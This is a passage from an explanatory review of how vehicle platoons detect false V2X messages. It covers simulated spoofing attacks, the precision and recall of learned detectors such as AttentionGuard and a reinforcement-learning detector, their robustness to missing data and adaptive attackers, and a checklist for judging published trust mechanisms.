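| All groups combined | 66 | 7 |

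Only the increase in collisions for the speed attacks is clearly larger than chance would explain. Each case was run only once, and two runs with the same underlying risk could easily differ by about ten collisions. Four groups of attacks had fewer collisions than normal traffic, but this is no reason to think that they made driving safer.

Even for speed, only 17 of the 39 extra collisions could have come directly from a vehicle acting on a false message. The rest may be due to chance or to knock-on effects. Gaber and colleagues recorded one knock-on effect that didn't lead to a crash. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, so vehicle A behind it began to move. A then honestly reported its movement, so vehicle B began to move too. B had acted only on true messages, so a check of their content would have found nothing wrong.

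Some effects appear in counts of near misses but not in counts of collisions. With false vehicle dimensions, collisions stayed at 66, but encounters in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding rose from 794 to 861.

The 66 collisions that occurred without any attack are a reason to be cautious about the simulation itself. Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's normal rule for keeping a safe speed behind the vehicle in front while a safety application controlled a vehicle. In one crash, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s, and the car behind accelerated into it. A real car with radar would probably have braked. A simple check of the reported speed against the sender's changes in position could also have exposed the false report. The researchers have not yet added a detector, so their results show the harm that a trust mechanism would have to prevent, but not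 whether such a mechanism can prevent it.

### Learned detectors

Neural networks and other learned detectors often score well on simulated messages. Kalogiannis and colleagues replaced the Kalman filter with statistical models of steady driving, joining and leaving. Their detector reached an F1 score of about 0.87 and could tell manoeuvres from attacks.

*AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) uses data from the same project to train a transformer, a neural network that relates all parts of a sequence to each other. The transformer processes one second of a platoon's movements at a time. The data covers nine types of attack by the leader or the third car, at speeds from 50 to 150 km/h, including while cars join and leave.

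The highest F1 score that Li and colleagues highlight for their detector, 0.95, is for a model that was trained for one particular car and decides once a second. They also highlight decisions every 0.1 seconds, but at that interval the best model for a single car scored 0.92 and the general model 0.89. The study doesn't measure detection delay, which is different from the interval between decisions.

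The scores are averages over attack and normal driving, weighted by how often each occurs, and normal driving makes up 78% of the data. The published counts for the general model, with a decision every half second, are less favourable than these scores.

| | Weighted average | Attacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The detector found 93% of the moments labelled as attacks, but a third of its alarms were false, and it flagged 13% of normal moments. If a platoon opened its gaps after every alarm, it would rarely drive in close formation.

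Some of these false alarms may be correct detections, though. Li and colleagues labelled a moment as an attack only if the car's movement differed from its movement in the same simulation without an attack, so a false message that hadn't yet affected anyone counted as normal. The detector was trained on the same labels, so it learns to recognise disturbed movement instead of false messages and may tend to react only once an attack has affected how cars move.

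Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, studied how missing data affects detection. They trained a detector by reinforcement learning, penalizing missed attacks more than false alarms, and compared it with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows F1 scores on VeReMi messages before and after they removed 20% of the values at random.

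| False data | Reinforcement learning, complete | Reinforcement learning, 20% missing | XGBoost, complete | XGBoost, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant position | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Constant offset | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Random position | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Random speed | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Delayed messages | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

(The text of the paper gives 0.88 instead of 0.58 for a constant position with missing data, but this must be a slip, because it also reports a drop of 41%.)

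The 0.98 for a constant offset is surprising, since the car's movement doesn't reveal the offset. The detector may have learned where the roads in Luxembourg are and recognised positions beside them. If so, it would need retraining for each city.

Sedar and Kalalas then let an attacker fill in the missing values with plausible numbers. This attack succeeded in 58% to 78% of attempts against the reinforcement-learning detector, but in at most 35% against XGBoost. The reinforcement-learning detector's F1 score stayed between 0.78 and 0.88, so it must still have caught at least 64% of all false messages. The success rates must therefore cover only some of the false messages, presumably those that the attacker altered.

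In another test, the attacker suppressed values in complete data. This time, reinforcement learning did better, with an F1 score of 0.93 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.83 for XGBoost. Both detectors had scored almost perfectly on the same false speeds without these attacks, so the original scores did not indicate which would do better under either attack. Detectors therefore need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them.

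### A checklist for published trust mechanisms

1. Did the test include faulty peers and honest peers that changed their plans?
2. Did the attackers know the mechanism's limits, and did any of them stay just within those limits?
3. Did the researchers compare the mechanism with believing everyone, believing no one and a fixed margin that costs the same time?
4. Could the agents react to the reports and to each other, or did the researchers only score recorded messages?
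5. What share of alarms would be false if attackers were as rare as they are likely to be in practice?
6. How long after the first false report did the agent respond, and how close did any two agents come?
7. How much time did the mechanism cost when everybody was honest, and how long did a wrongly accused peer take to recover?
8. Does the mechanism depend on a clear view, an honest majority of witnesses or permanent identities, and what happens without them?
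9. Did the researchers repeat the test with different random starting conditions, and is the improvement larger than the differences between runs?
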